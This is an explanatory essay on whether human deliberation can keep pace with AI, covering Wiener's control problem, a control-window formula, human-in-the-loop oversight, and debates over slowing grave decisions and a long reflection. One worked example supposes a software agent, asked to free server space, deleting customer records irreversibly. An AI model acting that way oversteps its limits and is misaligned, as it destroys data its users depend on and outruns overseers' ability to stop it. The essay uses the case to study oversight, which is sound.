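# Human Decision Speed and Machine Speed: Whether Slow Reflection Can Keep Pace with AI

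## Why a gap in speed is a problem of control

Human pace is the speed at which people can gather reasons, weigh them, consult others and change their minds, which can take anywhere from minutes to years. Automated systems operate at machine speed when they act faster, or in greater volume, than people can follow case by case. The gap between the two is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has extended it to work that used to need a person's judgement, such as writing software, halting suspicious payments or taking down abusive posts. The debate is over whether people should keep some decisions at their own pace, and whether they could.

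*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is the classic statement of the problem. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, disputed the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with what it does. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, published a rebuttal the same year.

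Wiener grants that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he doubts that they will understand it in time. A fast machine can finish its task before anyone has grasped how it is doing it, so any criticism comes too late to change the result. He compares this to a car that hits a wall before the driver can react to what he sees and stop.

Wiener then argues that control depends on feedback. A person acts, sees the result and corrects. An operator therefore needs both a switch that would stop the machine and the information to know when to use it. Wiener compares the lack of this information to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he no longer receives signals about his body's position. The sorcerer's apprentice of the fable, who sets a broom to carrying water, does know that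 something is wrong, but he might drown before he could find the counter-spell in his master's library.

The example closest to ordinary business is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles pile up and bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory need not be fast in absolute terms, as long as it fills the warehouse faster than news of the market reaches the owner. Wiener argues that man and machine work on two time scales that do not match, and that similar problems arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales act jointly, whichever is faster. In science, where fifty years are like a day in one person's life, the individual scientist is the faster partner and can see only a small part of the process he serves.

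Wiener concludes from this that if a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before it has finished, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The number of bottles is such an imitation, later called a proxy goal. It is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a machine can meet it without giving them what they want. But where people can halt a machine and undo what it has done, they can start with a crude purpose and correct it as they go.

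### The control window

Wiener wrote down no formula, but his argument implies one. Let the control window, W, be the time between the first sign that something is going wrong and the point after which nobody can undo it. Then people keep control only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < W$$

The terms are added because each step has to wait for the one before it. If no sign appears until the damage is complete, W is zero, and reacting quickly doesn't help.

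The first example is the bottle factory, with invented figures. Demand falls, stock begins to rise, and the owner has enough cash to carry five months of unsold bottles, so W is about 150 days. He counts his stock monthly and notices the rise within 30 days. He needs another 30 to tell a lasting fall in demand from a bad season, ten to decide and five to shut down the line. That makes 75 days, half the window, so the firm survives. An owner who thinks just as quickly but looks only at half-yearly accounts may take 180 days to notice, and by then he is bankrupt.

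Now suppose that a company has told a software agent (an AI system that uses other programs to carry out a task in many steps) to free up space on its servers, and the agent has begun to delete customer records at 50 a second. There are 20,000 records and no backup. The company could survive losing some of them but not all, so W is 400 seconds. An alarm goes off after 30 seconds. An engineer spends five minutes reading the log, two minutes checking with a colleague that a sudden stop will not break something else, and 15 seconds stopping the agent. This takes 465 seconds in total, so the agent stops about a minute after the last record has been deleted.

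The engineer could have done much better by hitting stop as soon as the alarm went off, which would have taken 45 seconds and lost 2,250 records. But this meets the condition by removing the two middle terms, the only ones that involved any thinking. It also fails if the company runs ten such agents at once, because W then shrinks to 40 seconds. A backup would have helped more than any amount of alertness, because it makes the deletion reversible and so lengthens the window without requiring anyone to act faster.

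### How wide the gap is

Reaction time sets the lower limit on how fast a person can respond. Francis Galton first measured it in the nineteenth century and reported less than 190 milliseconds for young people responding to something they saw. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, note that recent large studies have found slower times, partly because computer equipment adds delays. In the experiment reported in *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, people pressed a key about 265 milliseconds after an arrow appeared, and about 110 of those milliseconds passed before the brain's visual response. People therefore need roughly a quarter of a second to notice something and act on it without stopping to think.

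*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the information throughput of human behaviour, about 10 bits per second. (One bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question.) A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The same method gives about 5 bits per second for champions memorising binary digits, 12 for a record-holder studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, and 28 to 45 for reading. The estimate of 10 is therefore only an order of magnitude, but the differences between tasks are tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in.

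*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. It counts which key a person presses, for example, but not how hard. The task must therefore have a criterion of success. Someone who spends a week deciding whether to resign and then says yes has produced one bit, and the figure doesn't measure anything that happened during that week. It is good evidence that people take in and give out information slowly, but poor evidence about how long a grave decision should take.

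Machine writing speed is usually measured in tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model from the AI company Anthropic, at 69 tokens per second on its highest effort setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model's successor writes up to 30% faster, and that an optional fast mode multiplies the rate by up to 2.5. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in mid-2026 was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens per second. The table converts Zheng and Meister's range for reading to words per minute, assuming one bit per character and five characters per word.

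| Activity | Rate | Words per minute, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled typing | 10 bits/s | 120 |
| Narration at a comfortable pace for listeners | 13 bits/s | 160 |
| Reading | 28–45 bits/s | 340–540 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, highest effort | 69 tokens/s | 3,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 tokens/s | 34,000 |
| Mercury 2 | 939 tokens/s | 42,000 |

A person who reads 400 words a minute needs about eight minutes to read one minute of Fable 5.1's output and nearly an hour and a half to read one minute of Ultrafast output, and would need longer to check either.

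That is only one copy of one model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that took 30 hours to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one that a computer can check line by line. If every agent had written without pause at 69 tokens per second, the team would have written about 5.6 billion words, which would take a person about 27 years to read without sleeping. The true figure must be far lower, since agents spend time waiting for other programs, but even a hundredth of that text would take about three months to read.

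In that case nobody had to read it all, because a proof-checking program called Lean can verify every step. The purpose was also about as exact as a purpose can be, so Wiener's demand was unusually easy to meet. Few tasks have such an exact purpose or can be checked so completely. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes another trial, in which one engineer asked for a prototype operating system and more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code around the clock for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop, but no program can verify that it is the operating system the engineer would have wanted on reflection.

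### Delay, number and length

Comparisons like these mix three things that people call speed: the delay before a single decision, the number of decisions in a given time, and the time the whole process takes. In practice, a system can be fast in one sense and slow in another, and each kind of speed problem calls for a different remedy.

People can still respond with less delay than a model. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines the wait for an answer as the time from sending a request to receiving the first token of the reply, including any time the model spends reasoning. For Fable 5.1 at low effort, the wait was 2.27 seconds, about nine times as long as it takes a person to press a key. The tasks are not equivalent, because the model has begun an answer that might take a person an hour. But where delay is the only problem, a forced pause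 before the machine acts will solve it.

Making AI agents pause for human approval does little to help when there are many agents. If each of 1,000 agents needs one approval an hour and each approval takes a person one minute, the approvals require 1,000 minutes of attention every hour. That would occupy 17 people working without a break, and a minute is not long to weigh a decision. With fewer reviewers, the queue will grow no matter how long the agents can wait.

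A whole process can become much shorter even when its individual steps barely speed up. Anthropic's earlier formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, by dozens of agents, took 11 days. The drop to 30 hours is nearly ninefold, far more than a 30% gain in writing speed can explain. Most of the rest probably came from using more agents. OpenAI reports a similar change on a smaller scale. Its researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning, but with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. They now have to make several judgements a day instead of one, without a night in between.

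### Speed for the person who is judged

The discussion so far has looked at speed from the controller's point of view. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) takes the point of view of the people about whom automated systems decide, and distinguishes four dimensions of speed. Duration is how long the system takes to reach a judgement. Timing is whether it steps in before or after the act. Frequency is how often it judges, and lived time is how the person being judged experiences all this.

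Susser points out that the things people judge take time to unfold, which the control condition leaves out. A message that reads as a death threat may turn out, a few posts later, to come from a friend whom the recipient has just lured to a surprise party. The information needed to tell may not exist when the message is posted, so even a faster or cleverer system has to wait or guess.

Speed changes the timing of control by making it possible to prevent what people could once only punish. A filter can block a post before it appears, and an ignition lock can stop a drunk driver from starting a car. Susser worries that prevention will become the default simply because it is feasible, and that a badly drafted rule does more damage when nobody can evade it. More frequent judgement has a similar effect on assessments such as credit scores, which used to develop over years. When every missed payment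 counts immediately, people have less time to notice and correct a mistake.

Lived time affects whether people accept a decision. They need time to understand a judgement before they can learn from it or contest it. Susser acknowledges that this is speculation, and does not think speed is always bad. The US Constitution, for example, guarantees defendants a speedy trial, even if that means leaving some evidence out.

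### Judgement, optimisation and the loop

The dispute also involves a distinction between reflective judgement and optimisation. Reflective judgement means weighing reasons to decide what to do, and the goal itself can be questioned. Optimisation means searching for the action that scores best on a fixed goal. Wiener's factory optimises the number of bottles, while an owner who asks whether he should be in the bottle trade at all is using reflective judgement. People disagree about whether the two differ in kind or only in how much the search takes into account.

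The other pair concerns the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts, so no harm begins until that person has finished thinking, but the work goes no faster than the approvals. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a watching person stops it. This keeps the machine's speed, but the control condition has to hold every time something goes wrong. Much of public life depends on such arrangements. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes current institutions as resting on assumptions about "the sufficiency of oversight at human speed".

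People who accept the condition disagree about which part of it to change. Some would keep the most serious decisions at human pace, and a few want humanity to postpone irreversible choices until it has thought them through, in what they call a long reflection. Others would let people set aims slowly while machines pursue them fast, or would use AI to speed up human reflection itself. Opponents of these proposals include those who would hand over decisions to machines when delay would lead to deaths or lose a competition, and those who expect people and institutions to keep setting the pace, whatever machines can do.

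## The case for keeping grave decisions at human pace

People who hold this position want a person or group to have time to weigh four kinds of decision before anything happens: decisions to kill, decisions that nobody can undo, decisions about someone's rights or standing, and changes to the basic rules of a political system. They do not object to machines translating, searching, scheduling or checking proofs as fast as possible.

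The fullest recent statement of this position is Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter setting out Catholic Church teaching) released in May 2026. Leo accepts that AI often surpasses people in speed and brings real benefits, but his demands vary with what is at stake. He rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. For war, he adds a criterion he calls the "moral timeframe" for judgement. AI tends to hurry decisions, he says, but speed and efficiency should never be the supreme motive for an irreversible one. For decisions about jobs, credit, public services and reputations, he objects to full delegation and wants someone to be able to justify the result and others to be able to challenge it. For the adoption of AI as a whole, he asks for prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes a slower pace, because norms and institutions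 develop more slowly than the technology.

The word "irreversible" needs a limit, which the encyclical doesn't give. Taken literally, it would cover selling a house or deleting a draft. The sentence appears in a passage about weapons, so Leo presumably means graver decisions, and the sensible reading is a decision whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or harm. That still includes many decisions outside war, such as amputating a limb or wiping a company's only customer records.

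Four separate arguments support the position. They protect different decisions, and some of them require much less time than others.

### Someone has to own the decision

The argument from responsibility is that somebody must be able to answer for a grave decision. That means explaining the reasons for it and why they were good enough, which a person can honestly do only if they weighed those reasons before acting. If a machine acts before anyone could have weighed them, nobody can answer for the decision. Leo XIV denies that the machine can answer for it instead. In reply to people who suggest that "artificial moral agents" might tell right from wrong more consistently than humans do, he argues that moral judgement involves conscience and personal responsibility, which calculation cannot supply. He therefore wants investigators to be able to trace every military decision back through the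 people who designed, trained, authorised and used the system.

Tracing a decision doesn't by itself require any delay beforehand, though. Courts can assign liability after the event, however fast it was, as when a carmaker is liable for a brake that failed in a tenth of a second. So the argument for human pace needs the stronger claim that someone must judge the particular case beforehand. Where the harm is reversible, liability may be enough, because the victim can get the money or the job back, but nobody can compensate the dead. The argument is therefore strongest for the lethal and irreversible decisions that Leo singles out, and rather weak for most others.

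Waiting can also kill people. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and could die if someone must deliberate first. Defenders of human pace could reply that a commander can decide in advance, with plenty of time, that the ship will shoot down incoming missiles. The commander can take responsibility for that decision because firing at a missile involves no judgement about a person. Choosing which people to attack is different, since the facts that matter, such as whether a man is surrendering, may appear only at the last moment. An officer who had time to judge but let people die by delaying must also answer for that.

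### Consideration as well as a correct answer

Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a loan, and the refusal is correct because she would have defaulted. According to the argument from respect, the bank may still have wronged her if nobody considered her case. In Leo XIV's version, automated systems lack compassion, mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change. A score calculated from her record makes no allowance for change, but a person who listened to her might decide she deserved another chance. Leo also thinks people find it harder to object to an exclusion when it looks neutral and objective.

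The philosopher Hans Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, made a similar argument with examples from medicine. He asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them want to learn, and whether doctors should calm aggressive people by stimulating their brains electrically. He was troubled that these treatments work without appealing to the person's own motives, a concern that remains even if everyone consents and there are no side effects. He argued that each time people replace "the human way of dealing with human problems" with an impersonal mechanism, they take away some of the dignity of the person it is used on.

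Jonas was writing about changing people's behaviour, so his point applies to the loan only if deciding about a woman without hearing her also bypasses her. That seems right when something she could say might change the decision, but much less so when the decision depends on her date of birth.

The strongest objection to this argument is that human decisions are slow. A family that waits months for an official to consider its claim for housing support is unlikely to feel respected, and an official with two minutes for each file can give little of the consideration that the argument requires. The best reply is that people are owed a hearing, and delay is only a side effect that sometimes comes with it. An agency could let a machine approve claims at once and send every proposed refusal to a person, since people who get what they asked for have little to complain about. Leo objects to systems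 that exclude people without any possibility of appeal, so this arrangement would meet much of that objection. It doesn't work for jobs, where appointing one applicant means refusing the rest, so an employer who accepts the argument has to pay for the hours a person needs to consider them.

### Time to object

A democratic decision binds people who voted against it. They have reason to accept it if they had a chance to object and can try to reverse it later, and both take time. The political scientist William Scheuerman traces this idea through liberal thought in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002). Alexander Hamilton, defending the new US Constitution in *Federalist* 70, held that quick decisions in a legislature do more harm than good, because the clash of parties makes its decisions careful. He wanted the executive to act quickly, so he wanted to give executive power to one man.

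Scheuerman concludes from this division of labour that if the executive can act fastest, and a fast-changing economy keeps demanding fast responses, power will tend to shift to the executive. Leaders who want more power also have a motive to exaggerate or manufacture crises. Speed would then affect who makes decisions as well as how well they make them. Scheuerman adds that only systematic research could show whether acceleration has had this effect.

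The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration* (2003), describes a "desynchronized" society, in which some parts move faster than others. In Zantvoort's summary, Rosa argues that technology and the economy now change too quickly for democracy's slow procedures to steer them. According to the magazine D+C, Rosa also argues that constant change strains democracy by making people's identities more fragile, so that they long for unquestioned belonging, which right-wing populists exploit.

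Rosa's theory also poses a problem for anyone who wants to slow down. In an interview, Torres and Rosa (2021) discuss his claim that capitalist societies structurally require acceleration, because they need growth and innovation every year whether or not anyone wants them. Leo XIV wants a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". If Rosa is right, a government that tried this alone would endanger institutions that depend on growth. It is hard to tell how far he is right, because the theory is broad and there are few measurements. In his research proposal *SLOMODEMO*, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen calls the theory rich but says it lacks causal and empirical precision.

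Leo applies the argument to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. He thinks this is not enough if a few people choose the values. Communities must be able to discuss the values openly and make their own choices and corrections, instead of checking compliance with standards others have already set. On this view, a company would be wrong to choose the values quickly by itself, even if it chose excellent ones.

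Slow procedures, however, favour those who benefit from the status quo. Article V of the US Constitution makes amendment very difficult, and Scheuerman recalls that suffragists and supporters of a ban on child labour attacked it for that reason. The delay harmed women who could not vote and children who worked in factories. He reports two proposals that would reduce this harm without giving up deliberation. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would remove the states' power to block amendments. A re-elected president would propose an amendment, Congress would approve it, and voters would confirm it in referendums at the next two presidential elections. This would still take years, but the time would be used to consult voters twice. Andrew Arato would make political institutions easier to change while keeping strong protection for the Bill of Rights and the independence of judges.

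Making constitutions easy to amend also causes problems. Many US states did so in the nineteenth century, and their constitutions filled up with detailed rules on railroads and commerce that soon became outdated.

Scheuerman ends by doubting that deliberation has to be slow, since modern communications have removed the delays of Hamilton's day, when representatives spent a long time travelling and news could take weeks to arrive. But although people can now send an argument thousands of times faster, their ability to think it over has not sped up to match. People who lose a vote may also have to live under the new law for a while before they know what is wrong with it. Scheuerman leaves open how people can deliberate well at the speed of the internet.

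### Time to notice that the goal is wrong

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory found out too late that he was pursuing the wrong goal. Jonas argues that such mistakes become more dangerous as technology becomes more powerful. Earlier moral codes could judge an act by its immediate effects, because people had little power to affect anything beyond them. The effects of modern technology spread, accumulate and often cannot be undone. They also change the world in which people make the next decision, so experience is a poor guide, and people's ability to predict the results of their actions falls behind their ability to act. Jonas concludes that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint, which is the next best thing to wisdom. Ordinary politics won't provide that restraint, because many of the people at risk have not been born and so have no lobby.

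He gives no rule for how long to hold back, but the argument implies a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that a plan contains a serious flaw, *q* the probability that a delay would reveal the flaw if there is one, *L* the loss if people go ahead regardless, and *C* the cost of waiting. The delay is worthwhile if

$$p \times q \times L > C$$

Suppose a health agency could release engineered mosquitoes that would wipe out a malaria-carrying species and save 1,000 lives a year. Delaying the release for a six-month review would mean 500 more deaths. There is a 2% chance that the release would also ruin a food crop and eventually kill 100,000 people, and the review has an even chance of catching this flaw if it exists. The review would save 0.02 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 1,000 lives on average, so the agency should wait. If the review finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1%. A second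 review, equally likely to catch a flaw that the first one missed, would save about 505 lives and lose another 500, so it is barely worth doing. A third would save about 250 lives and lose 500, so the agency should not do it.

The argument thus justifies a temporary pause. It also depends on *L* being large, and *L* is large here only because nobody can recall the mosquitoes. If the agency could recall them, it would do better to release them now and watch what happens. If nobody uses the delay to look for flaws, *q* is zero and waiting has only downsides, however grave the decision. How often people use extra time well is an empirical question.

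Deaths from malaria during the review are as irreversible as deaths from a famine, so irreversibility alone cannot settle the matter in favour of waiting. Jonas's case is strongest for harms that would end humanity or the conditions for a genuinely human life, because no later generation could correct them. The proposal for a long reflection applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. For smaller harms, someone has to compare the harms of waiting and acting, and *p* is usually the hardest figure to estimate. Past warnings are of limited help in estimating it. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's remark that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them afterwards because things turned out well. The remark is fair, but it also means that when a predicted disaster does not happen, the warning may have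 worked or may have been unnecessary.

### Which steps depend on religion

Leo XIV starts from the belief that God created humanity, and holds that people find fulfilment in communion with God. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) supports his ban on handing lethal decisions to AI by citing a psalm in which God gives the earth to the children of Adam. But the arguments from legitimacy and error don't depend on such beliefs, because the first is based on what people who disagree owe one another and the second on how little anyone can foresee.

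The argument from responsibility depends on the premise that machines cannot answer for what they do. Leo puts this partly in spiritual terms, but a secular reader could accept it on the ground that blaming or punishing a present-day system achieves nothing. Secular campaigners accept the conclusion. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) cites the encyclical in support of a treaty on autonomous weapons, and reports that 130 states had by then backed a legally binding instrument to ban or regulate them. Governments can have many motives for backing such an instrument, so the number is better evidence that they agree on the rule than that they agree on the reasons for it.

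Leo relies most on religion when he discusses respect, because he bases human dignity on people's relation to God. Secular defenders need another basis, such as Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Jonas doubted, more generally, whether any ethics could restrain such extreme powers without a sense of the sacred, and he admitted that he was stuck on this question. But he thought that nobody could summon faith just because it would be useful, so ethics had to rest on reason.

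In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas later tried to give his ethics a foundation that was metaphysical rather than religious. *Responsibility* (Chernilo, 2017) explains the reasoning. Every living thing works to keep itself alive, and so treats its own continued existence as good. Because this holds for all life, Jonas takes the value to be objective and argues that what is objectively valuable ought to exist. Many philosophers reject that last step, since organisms' striving to survive doesn't obviously create a duty for anyone. A reader who agrees with them needs some other reason to care whether humanity continues, but could still insist that the woman who wanted a loan get a hearing.

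## The proposal for a long reflection before irreversible choices

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill argue that humanity should wait before making its largest choices, such as whether to settle other star systems and what to do with them. They propose a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, works out what it values before doing anything it cannot undo. Ord sets out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

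Ord places the reflection second in a plan of three steps. The first is existential security, which he defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The third step is to carry out whatever people have decided. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord compares this order to putting out fires and installing alarms and sprinklers before deciding how best to use what you have. Later generations can work out what the best future would be, but only if this one makes sure they get the chance. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, so the first step is far from complete.

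In Ord's version of the long reflection, people would hold back only from steps that might fix much of the future, such as settling other galaxies or committing everyone to one vision of the good life. They would not have to answer every question before taking such a step, as long as they were confident enough in the broad shape of their aim. Ord expects life, and progress in most areas, to continue during this period, which he compares to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields. MacAskill would spend many centuries reflecting before anyone spread to other stars. He also wants a variety of societies with fairly free migration between them, because where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better.

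Ord suggests a long reflection of centuries or more. In an interview quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere he has suggested perhaps a million years. He points out that people think for a while before committing to a career, and that humanity may last for billions of years. As a share of a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours of an 80-year life.

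### The argument from irreversibility

Past societies were often confident in moral views that were badly wrong. *For A Deep Reflection*, by a writer at the research organisation Forethought, argues that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that people today might take factory farming. Later generations could abolish slavery on Earth, but they might be unable to do so across galaxies that take millions of years to reach.

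Suppose that humanity has to choose how to settle the galaxy and cannot change its mind afterwards. If it acts now, it has a 60% chance of choosing well, and reflection would raise this to 90%. Count a good choice as worth 1 and a bad one as worth 0, and let *d* be the share of the value that the delay destroys. Acting now is worth 0.6 on average and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − *d*), so waiting wins unless the delay destroys more than a third of the value. In general, if *a* is the chance of choosing well now and *b* the chance after reflection, waiting wins when

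$$d < 1 - \frac{a}{b}$$

| Chance of choosing well now | Chance after reflection | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 67% |
| 60% | 90% | 33% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 60% | 65% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | None |

Humanity might also lose the chance to choose, because a catastrophe kills everyone or because someone acts without waiting for the rest. If *h* is the probability of that, and nothing of value survives it, the condition becomes

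$$b \times (1 - h) \times (1 - d) > a$$

In the original example, a 20% risk of losing the chance halves the acceptable loss from delay, from 33% to about 17%. Once the risk exceeds a third, waiting is the worse choice even if the delay causes no loss. This is why Ord puts safety first. If his one-in-six risk recurred every century, the total risk would pass a third after about 220 years. To keep the total below a third, a reflection of 10,000 years would need an annual risk below about one in 25,000.

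The result also depends on how bad a wrong choice would be. If a wrong choice would still be half as good as the right one, acting now is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.95, so the largest acceptable loss falls to 16%. But if a wrong choice would be as bad as the right one is good, because it fills the galaxy with suffering, acting now is worth only 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.8. Waiting would be worthwhile at up to a 75% risk of extinction, counting extinction as zero. People who mostly fear terrible futures therefore have more reason to wait, unless they think that humanity losing control during the wait would lead to one.

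As with the engineered mosquitoes, the case for waiting depends on nobody being able to correct the choice later.

### What a delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), estimates what humanity loses by settling space later. The supercluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would forgo more than 10 trillion lives. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long.

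On these figures, a reflection of 10,000 years loses 0.001% of the value. It would be worth having if it raised the chance of a good choice from 60% to 60.001%. An extinction risk of one in a million per year over the same period would destroy about 1% of the value, a thousand times as much as the delay. For anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning, the danger during the wait matters far more than its length.

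Even that small loss depends on an assumption about when humanity would end. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, shows that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Likewise, if a delay postponed humanity's end by as long as it postponed the settling of space, people would lose nothing. The loss Bostrom describes arises because the stars burn out at the same time whatever people do.

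Bostrom's main calculation counts everyone who might ever live. On a person-affecting view, which counts people who exist now or will exist anyway, he already noted in 2003 that speed matters more, since people alive today may die of old age before the benefits arrive. He develops the point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which asks when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. His simplest model compares launching it at once with never launching it. He assumes that a launch would either kill everyone immediately or lead to cures for ageing, which would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

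$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so the alternative to launching isn't safe either.

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe at the start, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The delay that gives people now alive the most years of life is

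$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years, and people then launch at a risk of 19%. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait about four years and launch at 3%. If it removes only a hundredth, they should launch at once, because they would be dying too fast for the small gains in safety to make up for it.

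Bostrom then adds complications, such as people caring less about the distant future or preferring not to gamble the life they have, but most of the resulting delays are still modest. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

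Bostrom's two papers can support different conclusions because he counts different people in each. A slightly lower risk of extinction is worth almost any delay if trillions of future lives matter, but if only existing people matter, about one in forty of them lose everything they stood to gain with each year of delay. But the 2026 paper conflicts less with the long reflection than it seems to, because it mostly concerns Ord's first step, reaching safety. The reflection would come after that, probably with much better medicine. If ageing had been cured by then, people alive today could live through centuries of reflection, and Bostrom finds that longer waits become worthwhile when death rates fall.

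Critics of the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly attack the person-affecting view it starts from. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objects that besides years of good life for themselves, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that caring about one's children favours delay but caring about one's parents favours haste. He also says that he endorses the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Kulveit's objection makes the 97% figure a poor guide to policy, but deaths during a delay matter on any view that counts existing people at all.

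### Whether anyone could hold the pause, or end it

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that nobody could stop irreversible change without controlling almost everything. Most such change comes from many small choices that push in the same direction. Millions of people bought cars and houses in the suburbs, for example, and cities came to be built around the car without anyone deciding that they should be. Undoing that would have been very expensive. Hanson thinks that changes like this become practically irreversible within a few decades. He says that preventing them for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that this coordination could fairly be called world government.

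Defenders can reply that the pause need only cover steps that no amount of money or effort could reverse. Such a rule would not restrict cars. It would also protect less, because small changes could add up and alter the values of the people doing the reflecting until nobody wanted to reverse them. Even this narrow rule would need an authority that, for centuries, could stop any spacecraft launched from anywhere, and rival powers would have to respect it.

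Hanson also worries that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Ord has suggested requiring a large supermajority for options that would close off many others, as constitutions often do. This guards against a rash majority, but it gives a minority the kind of veto that critics of Article V of the US Constitution complained about.

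Bostrom describes how a pause could last forever even if nobody wants it to. People may put off acting when the planned day comes, then do the same on each new date they set. Or the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors will then have their own reasons to wait. Competition would normally break this pattern, but a world authority has no competitors. If an endless pause would be worth little compared with a good future, a one-in-three chance of it would cancel the whole benefit of reflection in the 60% and 90% example.

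Recent versions of the proposal are looser. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one form of a broader aim, a society on track for a near-best future even if it does not yet know what that future is. It might have material abundance, very low risks of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments win over time. None of this requires a general halt to change. *Why viatopia is important* describes his idea of getting there through a global constitutional convention that keeps extending its work as members find more they need to consider. If each extension needed fresh agreement, the pause would end by default. This would remove the veto Hanson fears, but let an impatient minority end the reflection too soon.

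*For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as a very exact plan, and agrees that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years. It proposes instead a "deep reflection", which AI might shorten to a few years.

### Whether reflection would find the answer

The example assumes that reflection raises the chance of choosing well. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critic doubts this, arguing that people think better when they suffer for their mistakes. Groups that misunderstand the world do worse in war and trade. The critic argues that without that pressure, ideas would spread because they are fun to believe or make their holders look good. Without economic growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would use moral arguments to win resources. The critic accepts that the proposal may not forbid growth. Ord expects progress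 to continue in most areas, so the argument about growth applies only to a stricter version than his.

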